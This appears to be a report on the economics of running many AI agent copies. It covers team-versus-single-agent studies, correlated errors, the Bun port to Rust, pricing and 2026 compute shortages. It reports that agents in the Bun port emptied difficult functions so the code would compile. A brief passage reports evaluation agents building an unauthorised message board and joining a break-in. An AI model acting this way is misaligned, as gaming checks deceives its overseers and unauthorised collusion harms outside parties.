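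A customer can also run the sequential steps on a faster copy. In SemiAnalysis' chip tests, a copy that wrote nearly four times as fast cost about ten times as much per token. If the ten hours of sequential work ran four times as fast, 100 copies would finish the payment project in 3.4 hours, about 29 times faster than one ordinary copy. The token bill would about double, because only a tenth of the work would run at the higher price. Faster writing doesn't shorten a slow test run or a manager's review.

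Amdahl's law describes how much sooner extra workers can finish a fixed job. A firm processing 4,000 separate invoices has almost no results to merge, so adding copies keeps saving time until there is one for every invoice.

### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests, in five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents whose answers a program simply joined together, an orchestrator with workers, agents that debated as equals, and a hybrid of the last two. One model was no longer available for two of the tests, which left 260 combinations of model, test and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools, the same instructions and, in principle, the same total budget. The table shows how the success rates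 of the best and worst team arrangements differed from the single agent's.

| Test | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 percent | +80.8 percent | +57 percent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 percent | +9.2 percent | −35 percent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 percent | +5.6 percent | −11 percent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 percent | +1.7 percent | −19.2 percent |
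| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2 percent | −2.1 percent | −14.9 percent |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 percent | −39.1 percent | −70.0 percent |

These are relative changes, so the 80.8 percent gain on financial analysis is a rise in success from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. Across all the tests and team arrangements, the average change was −0.3 percent. The smaller differences on the two programming tests mean little, because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each.

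The financial questions were easy to divide into separate searches. One worker could research news and regulation, another company filings and a third operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another, and its research was often too narrow.

In PlanCraft, each action changes what the agent can do next. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team with an orchestrator split this job among three agents. One looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and the third crafted the wall. The messages between them used up budget that the single agent could spend on planning. Part of the loss comes from the experiment's design, which made teams split even a three-step job. An orchestrator free to choose could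 have given the whole job to one agent.

The token budgets were also very small. A trial used 4,800 tokens on average, whereas Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses at least 100,000 on an hour of human work. Messages between agents might take up a smaller share of a longer job. It is also unclear how closely the budgets of teams and single agents matched. The paper reports that teams with an orchestrator had almost the same success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per token, which is impossible if they used equal numbers of tokens.

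Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, which they attribute to the lack of room for improvement. The evidence for that threshold is weak. Debate between agents still brought a small gain on Workbench, where single agents scored well above the threshold. In the paper's strictest check, the term linking a single agent's success to the effect of team size was also no longer statistically significant.

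*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) repeats another result from Kim and colleagues' study, that uncoordinated agents amplify errors up to 17.2 times. This number is an estimate, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures create. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

A Stanford study supports the general finding. According to The Decoder, the study compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using four models and two tests of multi-step reasoning. With the same computing budget, the single agent almost always did at least as well as the best team, but it was weaker on long contexts. Teams may therefore be most useful on jobs with too much material for one agent to read reliably.

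### How teams go wrong

To classify the errors they saw, Kim and colleagues drew on an earlier study by Cemri and colleagues (2025), which lists 14 kinds of failure in agent teams. The failures fall into three groups: faulty specifications, misalignment between agents and inadequate verification. All three could occur in the payment project. The orchestrator might fail to specify a currency, a worker might change the shared code without telling the others, or a reviewer might approve the change after tests that never ran the new code.

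Imas and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues for the finding that teams of agents fail on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and they attribute the failures to misalignment, lost context and poor verification. But single agents often fail too. They failed 53 percent of the time in Kim and colleagues' experiments, which is within that range. A team's failure rate is little evidence of the effect of teamwork unless single agents attempt the same tasks.

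An orchestrator did reduce one common error, overlooking facts already established, from a rate of 15.8 to 25.2 percent in single agents to 8.3 percent. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent with a plain orchestrator and 12.4 percent in hybrid teams, where workers dealt with both an orchestrator and their peers. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of agents with networks of computers, in which each machine also works from local information and any machine can fail. Engineers have long experience keeping such networks consistent, and some of their methods may work for agents.

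### Diminishing returns from larger teams

In his September 2026 post "Swarm scaling", quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), Toby Ord estimates that four agents need about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four uses about half as many tokens as the single agent, so working in parallel they could in theory finish in about half the time.

Ord summarises the pattern with an exponent, λ. Running n agents in parallel is worth as much as giving one agent n^λ times as many tokens. With perfect teamwork, λ would be 1. Imas and colleagues give his estimates as 0.48 to 0.68, so ten agents are worth as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens. To reach a fixed level of performance, n agents would be n^λ times as fast as one and use n^(1−λ) times as many tokens. If the same exponents held for 100 copies, the team would be 9 to 23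 times as fast and use 4 to 11 times as many tokens. A job that cost $100 with one copy would cost roughly $440 to $1,100.

A customer in a hurry might pay that, but one with no deadline would do better to use fewer copies and let them run longer. Unlike Amdahl's law, Ord's formula sets no upper limit on speedup, so it probably overestimates how much very large teams can speed up jobs with many sequential steps.

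Larger groups can also waste more of each member's time. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to exchange requests to complete their tasks. When the group doubled from 10 agents to 20, most models completed more tasks in total, but nearly all became less efficient. The efficiency score fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4 to 46.8 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. The agents struggled to keep up with the requests and hand in finished work on time.

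Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning turns rose faster than the number of agents. They tested teams of up to nine, and their fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then declined. These teams shared a fixed token budget, so each new member left less for the others. A customer who can afford more tokens doesn't face that limit, though the extra messages still take time.

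### Errors that identical copies share

Voting works well when copies make different mistakes. If five copies are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. If all five fail on the same questions, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single copy, but the customer pays five times as much.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how far copies fall short of independence. The title refers to an old finding that people in larger groups each contribute less. The paper uses a formula from survey statistics:

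effective team size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of agents, and ρ measures how strongly their answers agree, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. If ρ stays constant as the team grows, the effective size cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. With ρ at 0.85, a team of thirty agents has an effective size of about 1.2.

The experiments used teams of up to 30 copies of small open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B. Each copy answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice. In debates, the copies could see one another's answers between rounds. On a hard multiple-choice test, 30 debating copies had an effective size of about 1.2. On math problems with open-ended answers, debate limited the effective size to about 1.8, while teams whose copies reviewed only their own answers reached about 6.

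On the multiple-choice test, ρ was already about 0.97 before the copies communicated, so debate wasn't the main reason they agreed. Some of this agreement is harmless, since copies that all know the right answer will agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also checked whether copies were right and wrong on the same questions. By that measure, the effective team size hit a ceiling in every condition they tested, which is better evidence that the copies share errors.

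Accuracy on the mathematics problems did rise, from 10 percent to between 26 and 28 percent, but the copies gained slightly more from reviewing their own answers than from debate. When the researchers replaced the other copies' answers with answers to unrelated questions, the pattern was almost the same as with self-review, so the benefit seems to come from taking a second look. Debate is an inefficient way to get that benefit, since it needed 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent.

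One remedy is to mix models from different developers. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) argues that adding identical agents stops improving accuracy because their outputs are correlated, and that diverse teams can beat them with far fewer model calls. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. The ceiling on effective size rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice test and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the mathematics problems. Mixing was the only remedy they tried that raised the ceiling, but even a mixed team of thirty was worth fewer than three independent agents.

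Kim and colleagues got less encouraging results from 13 mixed teams on the web research test. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger member. The two studies are compatible because Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed small models of similar size, while Kim and colleagues combined strong models with weak ones. A weak model adds more mistakes as well as different ones. Ideally, a firm would get a second opinion on an AGI's work from a different AGI of about the same ability.

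In these voting experiments, every copy answered the same question. When copies instead do different parts of a job, a shared error may recur in every part, and another copy that checks the work may miss it too. A check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, such as adding up the payments or running the finished program, is more likely to catch it.

### Bidding for jobs in a simulated market

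In all these experiments, the researchers or an orchestrator decided what each agent did. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, instead simulated a market in which agents compete for work, much as people do on a freelance site. In each round, the market posts jobs with a budget, and every agent either bids or spends the round training to improve one skill. Clients can't observe an agent's skill directly, so they rely on its public rating for that type of job. The main version of the simulation scores each bid as

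score = rating^0.6 × (budget ÷ price)^0.4

An agent rated 0.8 that asks for the full budget ties with an agent rated 0.6 that asks for 65 percent of it. The simulation adds some random variation for clients' preferences, then matches agents with jobs, up to a limit on how many each agent can take. It then updates each agent's rating based on the quality of the finished work. In the baseline, each new result reduces the weight of older ones by 15 percent, so a rating reflects roughly seven jobs' worth of evidence.

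When the best human freelancer is fully booked, the next client has to hire somebody else, who earns money and builds up a rating. An agent that can run many copies never has to turn work down, so it can win every job for which it makes the best bid, and its rivals get fewer chances to prove themselves. Chiu and colleagues simulated 100 agents and found that raising the limit on simultaneous jobs concentrated work among those with the highest ratings. With only one type of job, a single agent could dominate the market.

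Work was spread more evenly among the agents when there were more types of job. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent has an equal share and close to 1 when one agent has nearly everything, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types. This happened because agents had a separate rating for each skill and could specialize in different jobs.

That result may not carry over to AGI. The simulated agents acted at random and had to build up each skill separately, whereas an AGI would start out competent at nearly all of them. If one developer's model were the best at all 64 types of job, it could win all the work. Having many types of job would spread the work only if different models were best, or cheapest, at different types. A high rating shared by all copies would also be fragile, because a flaw in their weights could produce many bad results before anyone noticed.

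Chiu and colleagues also ran the market with eight language models and two simple bidding programs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took the largest share, 15 percent, and its winning bids averaged 55 percent of the budget. Each agent could take at most three of the 16 jobs in each round, or about 19 percent, so the experiment can't show whether one language model would take over a market without such a limit.

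The market's rules also affected the agents' behaviour. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and spent less time training. Paying them according to the quality of their work made them train more. If customers ever assign work to copies through bidding, they will need rules that reward quality as well as low prices.

### Which results may fade

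The heavy losses on sequential planning are among the results most likely to shrink, because a better orchestrator would recognise when one copy should do a job alone. Lost context may also become less of a problem. Imas and colleagues point out that copies of one model can pass on their entire working context, whereas people have to summarise what they know. In their economic model, how well workers coordinate determines how large a firm can profitably grow. However, passing on a full context costs more than passing on a summary.

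Progress on teamwork has been slower than progress on single agents. Imas and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI researchers, agents trained as a team easily end up working independently instead of dividing the job. One of those researchers, Noam Brown, attributed less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents and most of the rest to single agents that can work for longer. If single agents keep improving faster than teams, customers will hire teams mainly for speed rather than for better results.

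Shared errors look more persistent. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, a Qwen model about four times larger agreed with its own copies more than the small one did, with ρ rising from 0.85 to 0.96 on the multiple-choice test. Much of the increase may come from the larger model getting more answers right. An AGI would make fewer mistakes than these models, but its copies would probably still make many of the same ones.

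## What large deployments of agents show

Most of the team experiments used 30 agents or fewer, on tasks that researchers chose. Some companies have now used larger teams on their own products. The best-documented case is the translation of Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code, into another programming language. One engineer did this in 11 days in May 2026, using up to 64 copies of Claude.

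### The port of Bun

Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the Zig programming language, and memory-handling mistakes kept causing crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it. The copies of Fable 5 used about $165,000 of tokens at the prices developers pay. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an early version of the model that was not yet available to ordinary customers.

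Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Four copies of Claude then handled each file. One translated it, two reviewed the translation for mistakes, and the fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner tried this procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448.

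The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft took about two days and that none of it worked. Most of the remaining time went on repairs. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and the software running the copies assigned them to copies by section of the code. Once the code compiled, the copies worked through the list of failing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new version when every test passed on all six platforms.

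The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, code inside a check called an assertion always runs, but the kind of assertion the copies used in Rust is removed from the finished program, along with any code inside it. One such assertion broke a feature that updates web pages while a developer edits them. The two reviewers for each file missed these faults, perhaps partly because they had the same weights as the translator.

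The new version seems to be an improvement overall. It fixes 128 bugs and is 2 to 5 percent faster in Sumner's tests. Anthropic's coding agent has run on it since June, and the programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his installation.

The port is also a check on the earlier conversions of tokens into human work. Three engineers working for a year put in about 6,000 hours. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, or 115,000 per hour of that work, which is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 100,000 to 1 million for GPT-5. They also read about 78 billion tokens, more than 90 percent of them from stored context. The bill was about $27.50 per hour of human work, compared with the $120 an hour Ord used for a software engineer.

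These figures depend on Sumner's guess about how long people would have taken, and they leave out his own time and the work done after the merge. He also says the team would never have attempted the port without AI, so the saving is hypothetical. If all 64 copies ran throughout the 11 days, they worked for nearly 17,000 hours. An hour of a copy's time would then have replaced only about 20 minutes of an engineer's, even though the copies together wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. Reviews, repairs and a slow disk account for much of the difference.

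### What made the work easy to divide and check

Bun's code was already split into separate files, and the guide gave every copy the same rules for translating them. Sumner kept the old design, so the copies had few decisions to make about what the program should do. The later stages produced lists of errors and failing tests that software could assign to the copies. The copies therefore needed little direct contact with one another.

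This fits Noam Brown's view that coordination among agents explains less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs. Imas and colleagues take that view from a September 2026 podcast interview. The Bun port also relied more on capable individual copies and a good plan than on coordination.

Checking was easy because the old program had already defined the correct behavior. Bun's tests make more than a million separate checks. The team had written the tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions.

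GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, had similar advantages when it rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Unlike Sumner, GitHub replaced the old code piece by piece. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), this took about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, with automated tests and human review, while the company kept releasing new versions. The average batch contained more than 6,000 lines, which is a lot for a reviewer to read closely.

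In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, a post about the hype, Jovanović (2026) points out that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of tokens. That is about 15 cents of tokens per line of new code, close to the 16 cents for Bun, whose port added about a million lines. Neither figure includes salaries.

Microsoft has advertised a bigger goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", as part of a plan to replace a billion lines of older code by 2030. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher Arie van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise multi-million-line systems in months. Bun's port roughly matched Microsoft's target rate, but it doesn't settle whether older systems can be modernised that quickly. An old banking or government system may have few tests, and the people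 who knew what it was meant to do may have left. Somebody would have to work out its intended behaviour before copies could translate it safely.

### Deployments outside software

Imas and colleagues report that OpenAI has run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems. Mathematics can be as easy to check as software, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. A failed attempt then costs little more than the tokens it used. Agents have difficulty dividing work among themselves, but this matters less in searching for a proof than in building a large program, because they can try different approaches and only one has to succeed.

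In laboratory science, answers usually have to come from experiments. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist is an agent that plans a research task, runs several helpers in parallel and consults online databases. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a scientist whose team would have saved years by having one of the system's insights at the start. His team already knew enough to recognise that the insight was valuable. People would have to test a new hypothesis before they knew whether it was valuable, and a thousand copies of the agent could produce hypotheses much faster than a laboratory could test them.

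It is even harder to check how well an AI runs a small business. The podcaster Robert Wiblin describes a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. He considers these odd experiments the best attempts so far to measure how much worse AI does at messy work than at clean, well-defined tasks. A café manager gets no list of failing tests, a bad decision about a supplier may take weeks to show up, and it is hard to repeat the same week with a different manager.

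### How much people still steer

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the copies' output for problems. About two minutes into the full run, some copies began setting aside or discarding changes that others were still making. He banned the commands responsible and split the copies among four working folders. Later, copies that had to make the code compile did so by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

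In both cases he changed the instructions and left the code to the copies, so one correction could improve the work of all 64. He could hardly have supervised them any other way, since the copies recorded 6,778 sets of changes and spending one minute on each would have taken 113 hours. He read a lot of the code but mainly checked whether the reviewers were catching mistakes.

Few companies leave this much of their everyday work to agents. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review all of that code. AI's share of new code was 25 percent in October 2024. These percentages measure how much code AI writes but give little indication of how much direction it needs. The news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

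That percentage covers both brief instructions and substantial rewriting, so it does not measure how much staff time the changes took. But even if a person spent only ten minutes on each of the 880 changes in every thousand that needed help, the work would take about 147 hours, however many copies were available, so extra copies would soon have to wait for someone to direct them.

Human involvement also limits how much agents speed up research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, although AI was automating some parts of it. The following month, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*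 (2026). Both could be true if AI helps mostly at particular stages. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reports that across the industry, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Agents may also organise themselves in ways nobody assigned. During an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up their own message board, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised break-in at another company.

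### Use inside companies

Meta's staff reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in one month. The Bun port used about 79 billion, counting everything the copies read and wrote, so Meta's total would be about 760 times as large if Meta counts tokens the same way.

Token counts measure how much AI a company uses, not how much useful work it gets. Some of Meta's use may reflect internal targets. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* cites Meta documents from late 2025 that set a target for agents to assist with 55 percent of code changes in certain groups. Employees with a usage target have a reason to use an agent even when it doesn't help. Apple reportedly gives its staff daily allowances instead, which would encourage them to save agents for the most useful jobs.

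Employees also ask AI for help with work that used to belong to other people. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) studied more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from Americans in eight groups of occupations, including design, law and sales. They used ChatGPT to match each message to a task in a government database of occupations. About 61.5 percent of the messages concerned generic work such as writing emails, 21.8 percent the user's own occupation and 16.8 percent another occupation. Of the messages that weren't about generic work, 43.5 percent concerned another occupation. Designers, for example, often asked for help with marketing and engineering.

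For typical users in the smallest workspaces, with two to five accounts, 18.9 percent of messages were about other occupations' work, compared with 16.3 percent in workspaces with more than 100 accounts. People may be turning to AI when they have no specialist to ask. But the messages do not show whether a colleague would otherwise have done the work, or whether the answers were good enough to use. Some requests were probably for work that nobody would have done without AI. The study is therefore better evidence that people are trying a wider range of tasks than that they are replacing colleagues with AI.

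### Who pays when an agent fails

Suppliers can charge for an agent per token, per user or per finished task, and this choice determines who bears the risk that the agent fails.

| The customer pays for | Who pays for failed attempts | Who pays for unusually heavy use | Who bears mistakes found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Seats (user accounts) | Customer, through the fixed fee | Supplier, up to any usage limit | Customer |
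| Finished tasks | Supplier | Supplier | Customer, unless the supplier gives a warranty |

A customer who pays by the token also pays for failed attempts. If Sumner had been an ordinary customer, the bill would have included the work that copies discarded and the functions they emptied. In return, paying by the token lets the customer control the process and stop a job that is going badly.

Seat pricing, a fixed fee per user, gives the customer a predictable bill. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Business this way. It suits assistants that each employee uses for a few hours a day. It works badly for the supplier when one employee starts a thousand copies, because the fee is the same as for one copy. Suppliers can protect themselves by limiting usage or charging separately for heavy use.

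Under per-task pricing, the supplier gets nothing for a failed attempt. If an agent cost $2.39 per attempt, as the Claude Sonnet 4 one did, and half its attempts succeeded, the supplier would have to charge at least $4.78 per finished task to break even. The supplier would also have to allow for customers who do the easy jobs themselves and send it only the hard ones. Per-task pricing works best when both sides can easily tell whether a task is finished, as with a customer-service query that the agent either resolves or passes to a person.

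Even then, the customer can pay for bad work. A supplier that had agreed to port Bun for a fixed price, payable when all the tests passed, would have earned the full fee with 19 faults still in the program. A warranty could cover such faults, but a supplier whose copies share a flaw might face claims from thousands of customers at once, so most suppliers would probably cap what they promised to pay.

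### Successes that companies choose to publicise

Anthropic and GitHub both sell the agents they used, so they have a commercial reason to publicise a success. Sumner's account is unusually frank about false starts, but he might never have written it if the port had failed. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists five companies that have rewritten or begun rewriting large amounts of code: Shopify, X, Discord, GitHub and Bun. The Shopify and Discord projects were still under way in November 2026. The list contains no abandoned rewrites, and nobody knows how many there have been.

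The missing failures would raise the cost of each successful port. Three engineers at $120 an hour would have cost about $720,000 for the year that Sumner estimated, more than four times the token bill. If failed ports cost as much as successful ones, ports like Bun's would be cheaper than hiring the engineers as long as more than about 23 percent succeeded. If only one in ten succeeded, each success would cost $1.65 million in tokens. Companies can often abandon a failing project early, which would lower the success rate needed to break even.

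Independent tests are less prone to this problem because the testers have less reason to hide a failure. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The difference in task probably explains the contrast with Bun as much as publicity does. The copies that ported Bun had a working program to imitate and a million checks to pass, whereas these agents had to come up with the idea themselves.

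## Prices, shortages and surpluses of AI compute

A firm can hire a thousand AI workers only if someone has enough free chips to run them. AI compute was reportedly scarce in spring 2026 and in surplus in late November, so the year is a fair test of whether AI workers are available on demand. They mostly seem to have been available to customers who paid by the token, but customers on flat-rate subscriptions ran into limits.

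### The shortage that Epoch AI forecast

In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple each year. If capacity started at ten times demand, demand would catch up in a little over two years.

The supply figure comes from Epoch AI's throughput model. The demand figure is weaker because it relies on counts of the tokens that Google and the whole industry had processed. The industry's total was about 5 billion tokens a second, including the tokens that models read. Nvidia's newest chips could have processed all of them running a model like Kimi K2.6, unless the inputs were very long, so the counts alone did not show a shortage.

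Epoch AI therefore also asked what would happen if more people used AI as heavily as staff at the largest technology companies. Apple reportedly let some engineers use $300 of tokens a day, and Meta's use of 60 trillion tokens in a month works out to about a million output tokens a day for each employee. About 14 million programmers worldwide used AI daily. If they all matched Meta's or Apple's rate, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest inputs Epoch AI considered, the newest chips could generate only 500 million a second. Epoch AI concluded that a compute shortage was probably near, especially for agents, and that tokens from large models would become more expensive while everyday users moved to smaller models.

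### Rationing in the spring

Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in late March heavy users of Claude were reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach the limits faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Weeks earlier, the head of its coding agent had said that a default setting for how the model thinks was now lower. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as the number of developers using its coding agent each week reached four million.

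The peak hours ran from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026). Demand seems to be highest then because Europe and the Americas are both at work. The rule would not have affected a firm in California that wanted its invoices checked overnight.

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, told Scientific American that subscriptions were the weak point because heavy users pay the same monthly fee as light ones. Most of the usage limits therefore applied to subscribers, not to customers who paid by the token. Heim thought companies preferred limits to higher prices because limits let everybody keep using the product. Companies can also, less visibly, send requests to a smaller model or have the model think less, in which case a subscriber may get a weaker worker without having to wait.

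Anthropic's demand for compute had grown faster than new data centres could be built. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. In May it agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic could get that much capacity quickly only because the building and its chips already existed.

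### Cheaper tokens and dearer chips

The price of a token, the rent of a chip and customers' total spending moved very differently over the rest of the year. The next table draws on *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) and *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026). Ramp is a company that manages business spending, and OpenRouter sells developers access to many companies' models.

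| Measure | Period in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens, Ramp's customers | March to September | Down 41 percent, from $1.15 to $0.68 |
| Average price per token, OpenRouter | January to mid-November | Down 83 percent |
| Rent per chip-hour, specialised cloud companies | Year to November | Up 48 percent |
| Tokens bought through OpenRouter | January to mid-November | Up 44-fold |
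| Spending through OpenRouter | January to mid-November | Up 7.6-fold |

Epoch AI's forecast was therefore half right. Compute did become scarcer, but the scarcity showed up in chip rents and not in the average price of a token. The two can move apart because

cost per token = rent per chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour

Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and generates 3 million tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost $1. If the rent rises by 48 percent, to $4.44, but better software and a smaller model triple the output, the cost of a million tokens falls to 49 cents. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, argues that AI companies are cutting the cost of a token faster than rents are rising, by shrinking models, reusing past answers and sending easy questions to smaller models.

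In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) puts more weight on competition. He says OpenAI and Anthropic are in a price war and also face pressure from cheaper open models, so AI companies charge less even as their costs rise. Companies can't sell below cost forever, so a customer who planned around such prices might face a sharp increase later. There was certainly some kind of price war, since the average price that Ramp's customers paid OpenAI fell 38 percent between the start of August and early September, and the price they paid Anthropic fell 22 percent. But Tunguz asks whether the leading developers can keep gross margins above 40 percent in 2027, which implies that they were still charging well above the cost of running the models. Open models also seem to have little influence on these customers, since Roytburg reports that only 3.6 percent of businesses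 on Ramp used open or Chinese models.

Part of the fall came from changes in usage rather than price cuts. The share of use going to the leading models dropped from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September, as companies set cheaper models as the default for their staff. Rereading stored context also lowers the average price, because it is discounted by up to 90 percent and agents do it often. If new input costs $1 per million tokens and stored input costs 10 cents, raising the stored share from 50 to 90 percent cuts the average price from 55 cents to 19 cents with no change in list prices. A firm that kept buying the best model for short jobs would have saved much less than 41 percent.

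AI companies' demand for chips to run experiments may also have raised chip rents for everyone else, independently of customer demand. Heim cites reports that about 60 percent of these companies' compute goes to research and development.

Rental prices are less certain than these trends. In mid-October the price of an H100 was $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

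### Why spending slowed

People often cite the Jevons paradox to argue that increased use will make up for lower token prices. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. Whether people also spend more depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises for each 1 percent fall in price. When the price falls, total spending rises if elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

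EconoTimes reports a price elasticity of demand of 5.5 on OpenRouter between April and June, but only 1.2 from October to mid-November. In the latest four-week comparison, customers used 39 percent more tokens and spent about the same amount, which implies an elasticity of about 1. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero, but at zero customers would have bought no extra tokens, and the same fall in price would have cut spending by 28 percent. The figure of 5.5 probably overstates how strongly buyers react to price, because better models and new customers also raised use that spring.

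Business spending shows the same slowdown. It rose 1.65 percent in October, an annual rate of about 22 percent, according to Ramp's economist (Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). In November it rose only 0.6 percent, when Thanksgiving held it down (Kharazian (2026), *Addressing myths on business AI spend*). Among Ramp's customers, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so a few budget decisions can move the total. The top 1 percent cut spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August, then raised it to a median of $10,200 a month by October. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee, less than the price of a basic ChatGPT subscription.

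Anthropic's accounts are more encouraging. Tunguz reports that its revenue grew 13.6-fold, to $16.3 billion, in the first half of 2026. Nearly half its revenue comes through direct contracts and cloud marketplaces that card data miss, so Ramp's figures don't represent the whole market. But these accounts end before most of the slowdown. Tunguz also notes that Anthropic's quarterly growth jumped from 48 to 132 percent after a new model, Opus 4.5, cut the cost per task. The model was also better, so it's unclear how much of the jump was due to price.

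The number of tokens matters more to the supply of AI workers than the number of dollars, and token use was still rising quickly. But people seem to have been directing most of that work. Stevens and Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use follows the same weekly pattern as their card spending, steady through the working week and sharply lower at weekends. Agents that worked around the clock would flatten this pattern. The data show no sign of a large AI workforce that keeps working outside office hours, though a few firms may run such agents without changing the total much, and people could still give agents long jobs during the working day.

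### The surplus of late November

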